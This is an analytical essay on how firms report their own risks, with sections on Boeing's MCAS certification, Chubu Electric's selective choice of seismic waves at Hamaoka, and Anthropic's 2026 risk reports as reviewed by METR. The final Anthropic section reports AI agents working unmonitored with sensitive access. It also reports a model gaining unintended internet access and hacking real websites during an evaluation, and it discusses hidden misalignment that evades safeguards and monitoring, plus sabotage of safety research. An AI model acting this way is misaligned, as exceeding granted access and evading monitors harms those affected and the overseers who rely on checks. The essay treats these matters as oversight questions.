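Boeing had finished its analysis of single and multiple failures before this change and did not repeat it. Its table of hazards still referred to the earlier limits. A new analysis might have drawn attention to MCAS and endangered the training goal. But it would also have taken time, and schedule pressure could explain the omission just as well, since the programme's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

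Another decision made that day was more closely linked to training. A few hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that the system worked only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Boeing's pilot did. Boeing's chief executive later said the company had wanted to leave out information that pilots did not need.

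Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff saw it operate during test flights. But the international panel found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to describe the change.

### One sensor

Each MAX had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the controls.

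In December 2015, an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Faulty readings came up again in June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS had kept countering the pilot's adjustments. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately if the data were faulty. Attendees at a meeting a week later concluded that Boeing did not need to redesign MCAS, because other systems would also react to a sensor failure. Boeing told the committee that its experts had expected pilots to manage the problem with familiar techniques.

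The recorded reasons for this conclusion were technical, so there is only indirect evidence that the training goal caused it. But keeping the single sensor made pilots the backup, and Boeing had just removed MCAS from their manual.

### The simulator result

FAA guidance assumed pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser, one that keeps moving on its own, and respond within about four seconds. Boeing assumed they would respond the same way to a false MCAS activation. But a faulty angle sensor also sets off several other warnings, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to all of them together. The international panel found no studies to support the reaction times the FAA assumed. As with the outdated emission factors for methane, a firm could follow the official guidance and still underestimate the risk.

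However, Boeing had its own evidence from simulator tests in 2012. One test pilot responded in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked colleagues whether pilots with training and knowledge of MCAS would react fast enough to justify rating the failure hazardous, or whether Boeing should raise the rating to catastrophic. Boeing's later documents kept the hazardous rating.

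Finding one slow pilot out of two is statistically consistent with a true share of slow pilots anywhere from about 1% to 99%, so Boeing had good reason to test more pilots before choosing the hazard class.

Six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 mentioned the slow reaction, and at least four authorised representatives worked on or received them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required anyone to do so. The MAX's two most senior managers said they had not known about the slow reaction either.

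In the same documents, the hazardous rating depended on pilots being trained to recognise the failure. Boeing was meanwhile trying to minimise extra training. It could argue that 737 pilots already knew how to handle a runaway stabiliser, but the engineer had asked about pilots who knew about MCAS. A catastrophic rating would have made relying on a single sensor hard to justify and strengthened the case for simulator training. Boeing therefore resolved an uncertain result in its own favour, as one would expect from self-serving bias, although the documents do not show that anyone chose the rating for that reason.

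Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also judged repeated MCAS activations to be no worse than a single one. On the Lion Air flight that crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, a false reading activated MCAS more than 20 times. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations.

### The decision to keep flying

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to stop a runaway stabiliser. The order did not mention MCAS, although an earlier draft had. In December, the agency estimated that, without a change to the software, the MAX fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying and expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019.

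This decision looks less reckless given how few aircraft were in service. The estimate covered about 4,800 aircraft over some 30 years. If the risk were spread evenly and every aircraft flew for the whole period, 400 aircraft flying for eight months would have about a 3% chance of a crash.

But that figure depends on the FAA's assumption that only 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If the share were 1 in 10, the chance would be about 24%. A false reading had already activated MCAS on two Lion Air flights. One crashed, and the crew of the other recovered with advice from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. Two flights are too few to estimate a rate, but they gave little support for the FAA's assumption.

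On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false reading, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. The agency's head had said there was not enough evidence to ground the aircraft sooner.

The FAA did not sell aircraft, but it relied on nearly the same assumption about pilots as Boeing. The committee attributes this to the agency's closeness to the industry, but Boeing and the FAA could also have made the same honest mistake. A draft FAA review in early 2019 found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but no breach of the rules.

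### How far one case can go

Investigators examined the MAX because it had crashed, so the case doesn't show how often manufacturers' assessments are biased. They received about 600,000 pages of records and knew which concerns had proved right. A similar search of records for an aircraft that never crashed might also turn up engineers' concerns that colleagues had dismissed. Boeing's earlier 787 had comparable problems. After battery fires grounded it in 2013, the NTSB identified flawed assumptions, inadequate testing and weak FAA oversight, but investigators examined that aircraft, too, because something had gone wrong.

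Delegation also coincided with decades of falling accident rates. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, says the FAA "has historically maintained an excellent safety record". That doesn't prove delegation is safe, because engines, navigation and pilot training improved over the same period. But if manufacturers had routinely understated catastrophic hazards, more new airliners would probably have crashed.

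Manufacturers also have a strong reason to be careful, because crashes are widely publicized and investigators usually find the cause. In the reporting model from the first section, this makes L, the penalty for understating a risk, unusually large. However, a manufacturer incurs L only if an accident happens, whereas Boeing would have lost the Southwest money as soon as the FAA required simulator training.

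The committee says it is hard to know whether Boeing's lack of openness about MCAS was deliberate deception or poor judgment. The 2013 minutes show that Boeing chose its wording deliberately. Its decisions about the sensor and the reaction time could have been honest errors, motivated judgment or both.

### Reform and the door plug

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed several of these failures. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. The FAA must also approve each of the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with those employees' work.

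Despite these changes, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found in February 2021 that the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of the Boeing employees who approve designs, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening, called a door plug, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair without recording it. The fault was in how Boeing built that aircraft, so the 2020 law's rules on design assumptions could not have prevented it.

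The accident also showed the limits of a final government inspection. Besides certifying a design, the FAA requires an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft. It took back the job of issuing these certificates for the MAX from Boeing in 2019, so its own inspectors had cleared the Alaska Airlines aircraft. They could hardly have seen that bolts were missing behind a finished cabin wall, and without a record of the repair they had no reason to look there.

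The FAA has since returned this authority to Boeing in stages. From September 2025, the company and the agency issued the certificates for new aircraft in alternating weeks. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that their findings were similar. In July 2026, the FAA allowed Boeing to issue the certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, while government inspectors continue to oversee its factories. By then, the FAA had also raised its limit on MAX production, imposed after the door-plug accident, from 38 aircraft a month to 47.

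Alternating the inspections was a sensible test because it let the FAA compare Boeing's findings with its own. But Boeing knew about the comparison and knew that Boeing's authority depended on the result, so its inspectors may have been more careful during the trial than they will be afterwards. Similarly, some factories in Gujarat may have run their filters properly only when they expected the auditor.

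## Japanese nuclear operators' earthquake and tsunami estimates

A nuclear operator's estimate of the worst earthquake or tsunami its plant must withstand may go untested for the plant's whole life. Suppose an operator expects shaking above a certain strength once in 10,000 years, but the true rate is once in 1,000. Over 40 years, the plant has only about a 4% chance of such shaking, so it will probably close without any sign that the risk was ten times higher than the operator thought. By contrast, a bank can compare its value-at-risk estimates with about 250 trading results a year, and the first crash of a 737 MAX came 19 months after the FAA certified the design.

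Combining plants provides somewhat better evidence. Fifty plants far apart, each running for 40 years, would have an 86% chance of at least one such event at the higher rate and 18% at the lower one. A single event would therefore suggest that the industry's estimates were too low, but it would provide little evidence about any other plant's estimate.

Even an honest estimate can be badly wrong when there are so few events to learn from. In March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at three reactors at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi has written that when the government licensed the first of these reactors in 1966, nobody imagined that a giant fault between two plates lay in front of it. He argues that outdated seismology made estimates of earthquakes and tsunamis too lenient. Tadano (2025), in *On Ground Motions Set without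 Specifying the Source*, quotes this passage on behalf of plaintiffs who want to stop another plant. His argument offers an innocent explanation for the original estimate, but not for the next 45 years, when seismologists learned much more about plate boundaries and TEPCO could have revised its figures.

### Setting the design earthquake

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant stands on the coast where scientists expect a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough. The company shut it down at the government's request after the Fukushima disaster. To restart two of the plant's reactors, the company had to convince the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) that they met stricter rules introduced in 2013. It applied for one reactor in 2014 and the other in 2015.

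The operator has to set a design ground motion, the strongest shaking the plant must withstand. It lists the earthquakes that could affect the site and calculates the shaking from each in two ways, as Kamisawa (2026) explains in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*. The response-spectrum method uses a formula, fitted to past earthquakes, that relates shaking to an earthquake's size and distance. The fault-model method simulates how a particular fault would break. The operator also allows for earthquakes on unidentified faults.

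Chubu Electric's *On the Design Ground Motion for the Hamaoka Nuclear Power Station* (2024) lists 25 design ground motions for Hamaoka's units 1 to 4. The response-spectrum method produced one, with a peak of 1,200 gals (980 gals equals the acceleration of gravity). The fault models produced 23, with peaks of up to 1,173 gals, and the allowance for unidentified faults produced one, with a peak of 1,034 gals.

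The operator has discretion at most of these steps, and the NRA challenged some of Chubu Electric's choices. The company at first did not think it had to treat part of a geological fold near the plant as an active fault, but agreed to in 2016. In May 2018, the NRA told it to include an earthquake on this fault, called A-17, among those it designed for. The NRA also wanted the company to assume that faults near the site could break at depths shallower than 8 km, and the company changed the depth to 5 km.

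Measurements from smaller earthquakes can test parts of an estimate, but they can't show how strong the largest earthquake will be. In 2009, a smaller earthquake in nearby Suruga Bay shook Hamaoka's unit 5 nearly three times as strongly as units 1 to 4. Investigators found soft ground beneath unit 5 that amplified the waves, and the company later set its design motion there at up to 2,094 gals.

### Twenty simulated waves

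Nobody can predict exactly how a fault will break, so the simulation fills in the details with random numbers and produces a different wave each time. Chubu Electric told the NRA in January 2019 that it ran 20 simulations for each case and averaged their response spectra, which describe how strongly each wave would shake structures of different stiffness. It said it would then use the wave closest to the average as the representative wave. Staff following this rule have no choices to make after drawing the random numbers.

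The company's *Report on Inappropriate Conduct in Setting the Design Ground Motion* (2026) describes two other methods that staff used in practice. In the first, they produced many sets of 20 waves (for example, 100 sets), each with its own representative wave, and then chose the set they wanted. The set they showed the NRA followed the rule, but the NRA did not know about the others.

They began using the second method in 2018, after the NRA's demands about A-17, when the first method no longer produced a suitable wave. According to Chubu Electric's *Summary of the Report* (2026), staff put all the waves, for example 2,000, into a spreadsheet and looked for ones that stayed within the design spectrum already derived by the response-spectrum method. They picked one as the representative, then selected 19 others whose average made it look like the natural choice.

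An example with invented numbers shows how much freedom each method gives. Suppose the simulated waves for one earthquake peak at 1,200 gals on average, with a standard deviation of 200. Under the rule described to the NRA, the representative wave would peak between about 1,100 and 1,300 gals 95% of the time. Someone who produced 100 sets and kept the one with the lowest representative wave could expect that wave to peak at about 1,080 gals. With the second method, they could choose a wave that peaks at 900 gals. About 130 of the 2,000 waves would be lower, enough to build a set that averages 900. A randomly drawn set would average that low about once in 100 billion attempts. Real waves shake the ground in three directions and at many frequencies, so the staff had less freedom than in this example.

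For some cases in which several faults break together, staff expected such strong shaking that they did not try the first method. They kept waves that stayed below or close to the design spectrum, for example no more than 10% above it, and chose one. They checked it with the designers of the plant's buildings and equipment before adopting it. This gave the designers a say in the hazard estimate, which should determine what the plant has to withstand.

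The company used representative waves in 225 cases. By March 2026 it had found documents showing that employees used the first method in at least 105 of them and the second in three, although employees said they had used the second in 80. In September, a committee of outside lawyers found misconduct, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 cases, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The committee could not judge the other 17 because records were missing.

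### How far the estimate was too low

Nobody has publicly established how much stronger the design motion should have been. In March the company said it did not yet know how the misconduct had affected the results. The contractor's reports left out the waves that staff had rejected. The misconduct may not have changed the 1,200-gal figure, which came from the response-spectrum method, but it could have kept stronger waves out of the fault-model results. Kamisawa, who writes for a group critical of nuclear power, guesses that staff wanted to avoid results far above 1,200 gals horizontally and 600 vertically.

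*Chubu Electric's Hamaoka Plant: More Concealment after an Internal Report* (Kanten, 2026) reports that the committee was wary of calling every act falsification or underestimation, because some of the technical questions are complicated. But in some assessments, staff had excluded results that showed strong shaking. Their screening also favoured waves that fitted the existing design, so any errors probably made the estimates too low more often than too high.

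### Why staff did it

The committee calculated that the shutdown cost Chubu Electric about ¥240 billion a year at 2025 fuel prices. Senior managers had made an early restart a major goal and harshly reprimanded the team over delays, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). In November 2018 the company's president, Satoru Katsuno, blamed the slow review simply on the company's lack of effort. The committee did not link him directly to the manipulation. It accepted that a company may manage its schedule, but said scolding people for missing deadlines they could hardly meet may push them into misconduct.

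Restart pressure cannot fully explain the first method, because staff were using it by about 2012, before the company applied to restart the reactors. They may have adopted it for technical convenience and kept it when more depended on the results. Restart pressure explains the second method better, because that method appeared when the NRA's demands made an acceptable result harder to reach. Similarly, in China, power plants' own readings diverged from satellite data mainly where the new limit was strictest.

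Some of the employees apparently believed they were doing nothing wrong. According to Wakasugi's *Reading the Investigation Report on the Hamaoka Case* (2026), the committee described a "unique justification theory" and a peculiar sense of justice within the company. This suggests motivated judgment about whether the choices were acceptable, but such judgment can't explain why the company told the NRA it was following one procedure when it was using another.

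### Warnings and a tip

In August 2018, members of the department that made the estimates objected that the documents for the NRA did not explain how staff chose the representative waves. Others later questioned the second method and said the documents should describe what staff were actually doing. The company did not correct the documents. In June 2018, it had appointed an expert from outside the ground-motion team to check them, but it had no rule requiring the approver to confirm that staff had addressed the expert's comments.

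In January 2021 an employee reported the problem to the company's helpline. The helpline asked the accused department to investigate itself, and staff there produced more sets of waves to support the official explanation. According to Kanten, someone wrote in an internal email that the most important thing was to keep the employee from going to outsiders such as the NRA. In March, the helpline told the employee it had found no compliance problem.

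The NRA saw the results for years without discovering how the company's staff had chosen them, and in September 2023 it broadly accepted the design motion. A former senior official at the regulator told a newspaper that it is very difficult to notice when someone has picked convenient data from thousands of calculations. The NRA had been able to challenge the assumptions about the fault and its depth because the company had to state them, but it could not detect how the waves had been chosen without knowing about simulations the company had not reported.

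According to the trade publication NEI Magazine, the NRA received a tip from outside the company in February 2025. The NRA contacted the company in May, held four meetings, and asked in October to see the contractor's original reports. The department reread those reports and only then told the company's compliance office that it could not reasonably explain them. The company informed the NRA on 18 December and the public on 5 January 2026.

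The contractor's records, not an earthquake, revealed that Chubu Electric's account of its estimates was false. NEI Magazine reports that NRA inspectors later found the company had asked its contractor to select favourable data from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases nearly 30,000. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reports that the misconduct continued after the NRA started asking questions. According to Kanten, staff created further documents in 2025 to support a selection procedure they had not followed, and showed these documents to the regulator.

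### After the disclosure

By January 2026, the NRA had suspended its review. In September, Katsuno, by then chairman, and Kingo Hayashi, his successor as president, announced their resignations, and the company decided to withdraw both applications (World Nuclear News, *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units*). Hayashi said the company would apply again after making reforms.

Chubu Electric submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister on 26 November and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that the company asked Katsuno to return half of six months' pay, and that a former head of the department responsible will return half of two years' salary. On 1 December, Japanese media reported that the NRA's staff had put the violation in the most serious of four categories.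 *Seismic Data Fraud at Japanese Nuclear Plant Rated "Most Serious"* (Zhang, 2026) adds that the authorities expected to penalise the company by the end of the year.

The company must start again after more than a decade, so it has lost far more than it could have gained from a slightly faster review. But it suffered this loss because someone informed the NRA. In the reporting model from the first section, L depended almost entirely on the chance of such a tip, and managers who tried to keep an employee from contacting the regulator were trying to reduce that chance.

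The rest of the application may be sound. By March, the company had searched about 44,000 pages of review documents for unit 4 and about 78,000 pages of supporting evidence, excluding the ground-motion estimates, and had found no similar cases. However, only the groups that had prepared the 44,000 pages had checked them by then, and the company could find only misconduct that left a trace in the documents.

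The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, the group Kamisawa writes for, wants the NRA to demand primary data instead of processed results (CNIC's *Data Fabrication Found in Formulating the Basic Earthquake Ground Motion*, 2026). In November 2026, an opposition member of parliament asked the NRA to run its own analysis, but the NRA declined, according to Shimbun Akahata's *The NRA Should Run Its Own Analysis* (2026), published by the member's party. An independent analysis could show whether someone had chosen an unusually mild wave, because a new set of 20 waves would probably give a stronger one. It would still depend on assumptions about which faults could break and how, which may stay untested for centuries.

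## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and its threshold for automated AI research

An AI developer's estimate that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe is about as hard to check against outcomes as a nuclear operator's estimate of the worst earthquake. But the developer's estimate depends partly on judgments about the present, which outsiders with access to the company's data can check. One is how much the developer's models are speeding up its own research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed this in February and August 2026, and an outside reviewer examined both assessments.

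Anthropic gets this much attention because it publishes more about its risk determinations than other developers do. More of its mistakes are therefore visible, but it doesn't necessarily make more of them.

### What a risk report contains

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3 of the policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use, and assesses four dangers:

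- A model with access to an organisation's systems could sabotage them, for example by altering the results of safety research.
- Models could automate research and speed up technical progress so much that they upset the balance of power between countries.
- Individuals or small groups could use a model to make known chemical or biological weapons.
- Better-resourced groups could use one to develop new weapons, deadlier than any past pandemic.

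For each danger, Anthropic describes what its models can do and what safeguards it has, then rates the risk. In February it rated the first three "very low", adding "but not negligible" for sabotage and known weapons. It rated the risk from new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. Because the ratings are words rather than probabilities, it would be hard to show later that one was wrong.

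Anthropic writes these reports itself. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, may request an outside review. It did not request one for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary by Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies' safety documents. The outside reviews described below came from agreements between Anthropic and the reviewer.

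The policy also sets capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. A bank that crosses a threshold in the capital rules must hold more capital, but Anthropic's policy binds it less tightly. Version 3 sets out what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do at each level, but doesn't require the company to do it if others don't. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz goes further and argues that nothing in the policy is a commitment. If he is right, Anthropic has less to gain from a low estimate than a bank does, though announcing that it had crossed a threshold would probably still bring more pressure to slow down.

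### The February report

Anthropic's argument about automated research took up about five of the report's more than 100 pages. Its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could carry out long software tasks to a high standard, but the company thought the model was far from fully automating research in any important field. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used the model.

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report using some unpublished material. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence was not enough to show it. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. A negative answer presumably supported the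 conclusion that the model could not automate research, so the error favoured the company, but a single miscounted answer is most likely carelessness.

METR also objected that the argument dealt mainly with full automation. Models could greatly speed up AI research while people still did part of the work, and that could be dangerous too.

If METR had relied only on the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field. A check that only compared Anthropic's ratings with outcomes would therefore have counted this rating as a success. METR updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, so the criticism seems to have had some effect on the report.

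### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, the company was using a threshold based on the speed of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version of the policy that took effect in July. A model meets the threshold if two conditions hold:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
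2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

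The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false. But readers could not tell whether that estimate was 1.2 or 1.97, and only 1.97 would suggest that the company might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic may have withheld the number to keep it from competitors, though it could have said the estimate was close to 2 without revealing much.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

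METR derived the estimate of 1.97 from Anthropic's own data, and nothing suggests that anyone adjusted it to fall below the threshold of 2. It resembles the readings just under the limit that pollution auditors reported in Gujarat, but those auditors reported hundreds of suspicious readings, and one estimate cannot show a pattern. Anthropic's discretion was in how to describe the estimate, which the evidence could not distinguish from the threshold.

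In the same week as METR's review, according to Cotra, Anthropic stated in the document for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The models had improved since July, which could explain the change of tone. The penalties for the two documents also differ. In the United States, investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of a share-offering document, whereas a vague sentence in a voluntary risk report carries little penalty. In the first section's reporting model, L is much larger for the share-offering document, and Anthropic was more candid there.

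### METR's estimate

To make its own estimate, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff work at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

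The main public evidence is AECI, an index that combines many benchmark scores into one. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that interval as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is between 40% and 50%. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

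The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from a single jump. The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. An internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress, but it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

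The threshold leaves room for judgment even when everyone agrees on the data. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained period, so someone has to decide how long a period must last to count as sustained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index rose by 28 points in the past year and by an average of 14 points a year before that. Measured against that average, the acceleration is 2. If a single earlier year with a rise of 16 points counts as the fastest sustained period, the acceleration is only 1.75.

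Whether the threshold has been met also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. That would still meet the threshold as Cotra summarizes it, because total progress has doubled and AI is plausibly the main reason, but it would not meet the threshold as worded in the August report, which concerned how much faster AI was making the research.

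Cotra's essay explains why people inside the company may give much higher figures. Suppose better methods and more computing power normally contribute one unit each to progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling total progress to four units requires three units from better methods, so methods must improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If their labour and that computing power matter equally, and the computing power does not increase, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. After allowing for uncertainty and for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra arrives at a rough figure of ten. Anthropic's staff informally put the speed-up of their own work at about twelve times. The company could therefore truthfully describe its research as going two, three or ten times as fast, depending on whether it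 measured total progress, improvement in methods or labour.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That view is reasonable given the central estimate of about 2, but the error range is also consistent with Anthropic not having crossed it.

### What METR could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that its public evidence is limited because Anthropic could redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what they covered.

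This outside review is unusual because the reviewer can state its verdict but not show most of the reasons for it. Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is plausible, since details of how it trains models would be valuable to competitors. The redactions also don't obviously favour the company, because METR published a higher figure than Anthropic had. But readers cannot check the 80% estimate, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

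METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. This is a weaker version of the problem in Gujarat, where a plant could replace an auditor whose readings it disliked. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. It did so partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

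Another limitation is that nearly four months passed between the date the August report describes and METR's verdict on it. At twice the old pace, that equals more than seven months of earlier progress.

### Two rewritten thresholds

Anthropic rewrote its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons between version 3.0 of the policy, in force in February, and version 3.4, in force from July. It disclosed both changes near the start of the August report, under separate headings.

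The new threshold for automated research is in some ways stricter than the argument Anthropic made in February. Models can meet it long before they fully automate anything, which addresses METR's main objection to the first report. It also includes a number, so an outsider with the data can test it. Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to parse but acceptable.

The change on new weapons looks more convenient. The earlier wording covered models that could "significantly help" a group develop such weapons, while the later wording covers models that "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Suppose a team already includes an experienced virologist, and a model halves the team's development time by planning experiments and finding mistakes. The model has helped significantly without replacing the virologist, so it would meet the old threshold but probably not the new one.

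The narrower wording is defensible. Almost any capable model gives a scientist some help, and people could argue endlessly about how much is significant. Most groups may also be unable to make such weapons because they lack scarce expertise, in which case the main worry is a model that can replace it. Mowshowitz calls this a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now considers no others.

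In February, Anthropic was least certain about the danger of new weapons, the only danger it did not rate "very low". Five months later, it had a threshold that was harder to reach. JPMorgan also introduced a new value-at-risk model when the old one had become inconvenient. In both cases, the timing alone does not prove the motive. But a firm that writes its own thresholds has discretion that banks and power plants lack. A power plant in China, for example, could misreport its sulphur dioxide emissions but could not raise the legal limit.

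Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its competitors to use this freedom to change or get around a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to act as though a model had crossed a threshold when it stays below but is obviously dangerous. Their judgment would then matter more than their rules. Mowshowitz would rather see developers keep to thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model are good at finding reasons for an exception.

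### Precautions and disclosures

Anthropic has also acted against its own interest when it was uncertain about a risk. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, against chemical and biological weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but said it could not rule this out. The safeguards include filters that check conversations as they happen, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. They also burden Anthropic, which has to vet customers whose legitimate work the filters would otherwise block.

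In both 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In 2025 it treated the model as if it had, but in 2026 it told the public that the threshold had "not yet" been crossed.

In the August 2026 report, Anthropic also disclosed a gap in those filters that had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it, and raised its rating of the risk from known weapons (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The filters came into use with Opus 4, so the gap was almost certainly open in February, when Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible". The February rating therefore relied on a safeguard that was not fully working. The error seems to have been honest, but it made the company look safer than it was.

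Outsiders might never have learned of the gap if Anthropic had not disclosed it. The company also disclosed that it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that some AI agents had worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also revealed the existence of Model 2, which it did not plan to release. Mowshowitz, who had doubted the value of risk reports, changed his mind because the company volunteered so much that it could have left out. This is good evidence against systematic concealment, although outsiders cannot tell what the company did leave out.

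### The argument about misalignment

Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer would reject. In August Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's argument supported a rating of "very low", but the company had become less certain and chose the higher rating out of caution.

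The argument divides the risk into misalignment that Anthropic knows about, hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and hidden misalignment that appears only in particular situations. For each, it considers how likely the problem is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to stop:

Risk = probability × harm if it occurs × share of harm not stopped

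But these quantities can depend on each other. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has hidden dangerous aims, and that safeguards would stop 95% of the harm. The remaining risk of catastrophe is 0.1% (0.02 × 0.05). But a model that had hidden its aims from every test might also be good at evading the safeguards. If the safeguards stopped only 20% of the harm, the remaining risk would be 1.6%, or 16 times as high. Mowshowitz makes the same objection to Anthropic's claim that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from broad hidden misalignment.

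Anthropic's main answer is that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. It concedes that several of its other claims would fail if this one did. The report includes a review of the argument by Claude, which raised the concern that Anthropic may have trained its models in ways that made its tests less reliable. Publishing this was candid, but Claude is not an outside reviewer, since Anthropic developed it.

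The company also relies on monitoring to catch a model that misbehaves. Mowshowitz doubts that this works well enough, because during one evaluation a model had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

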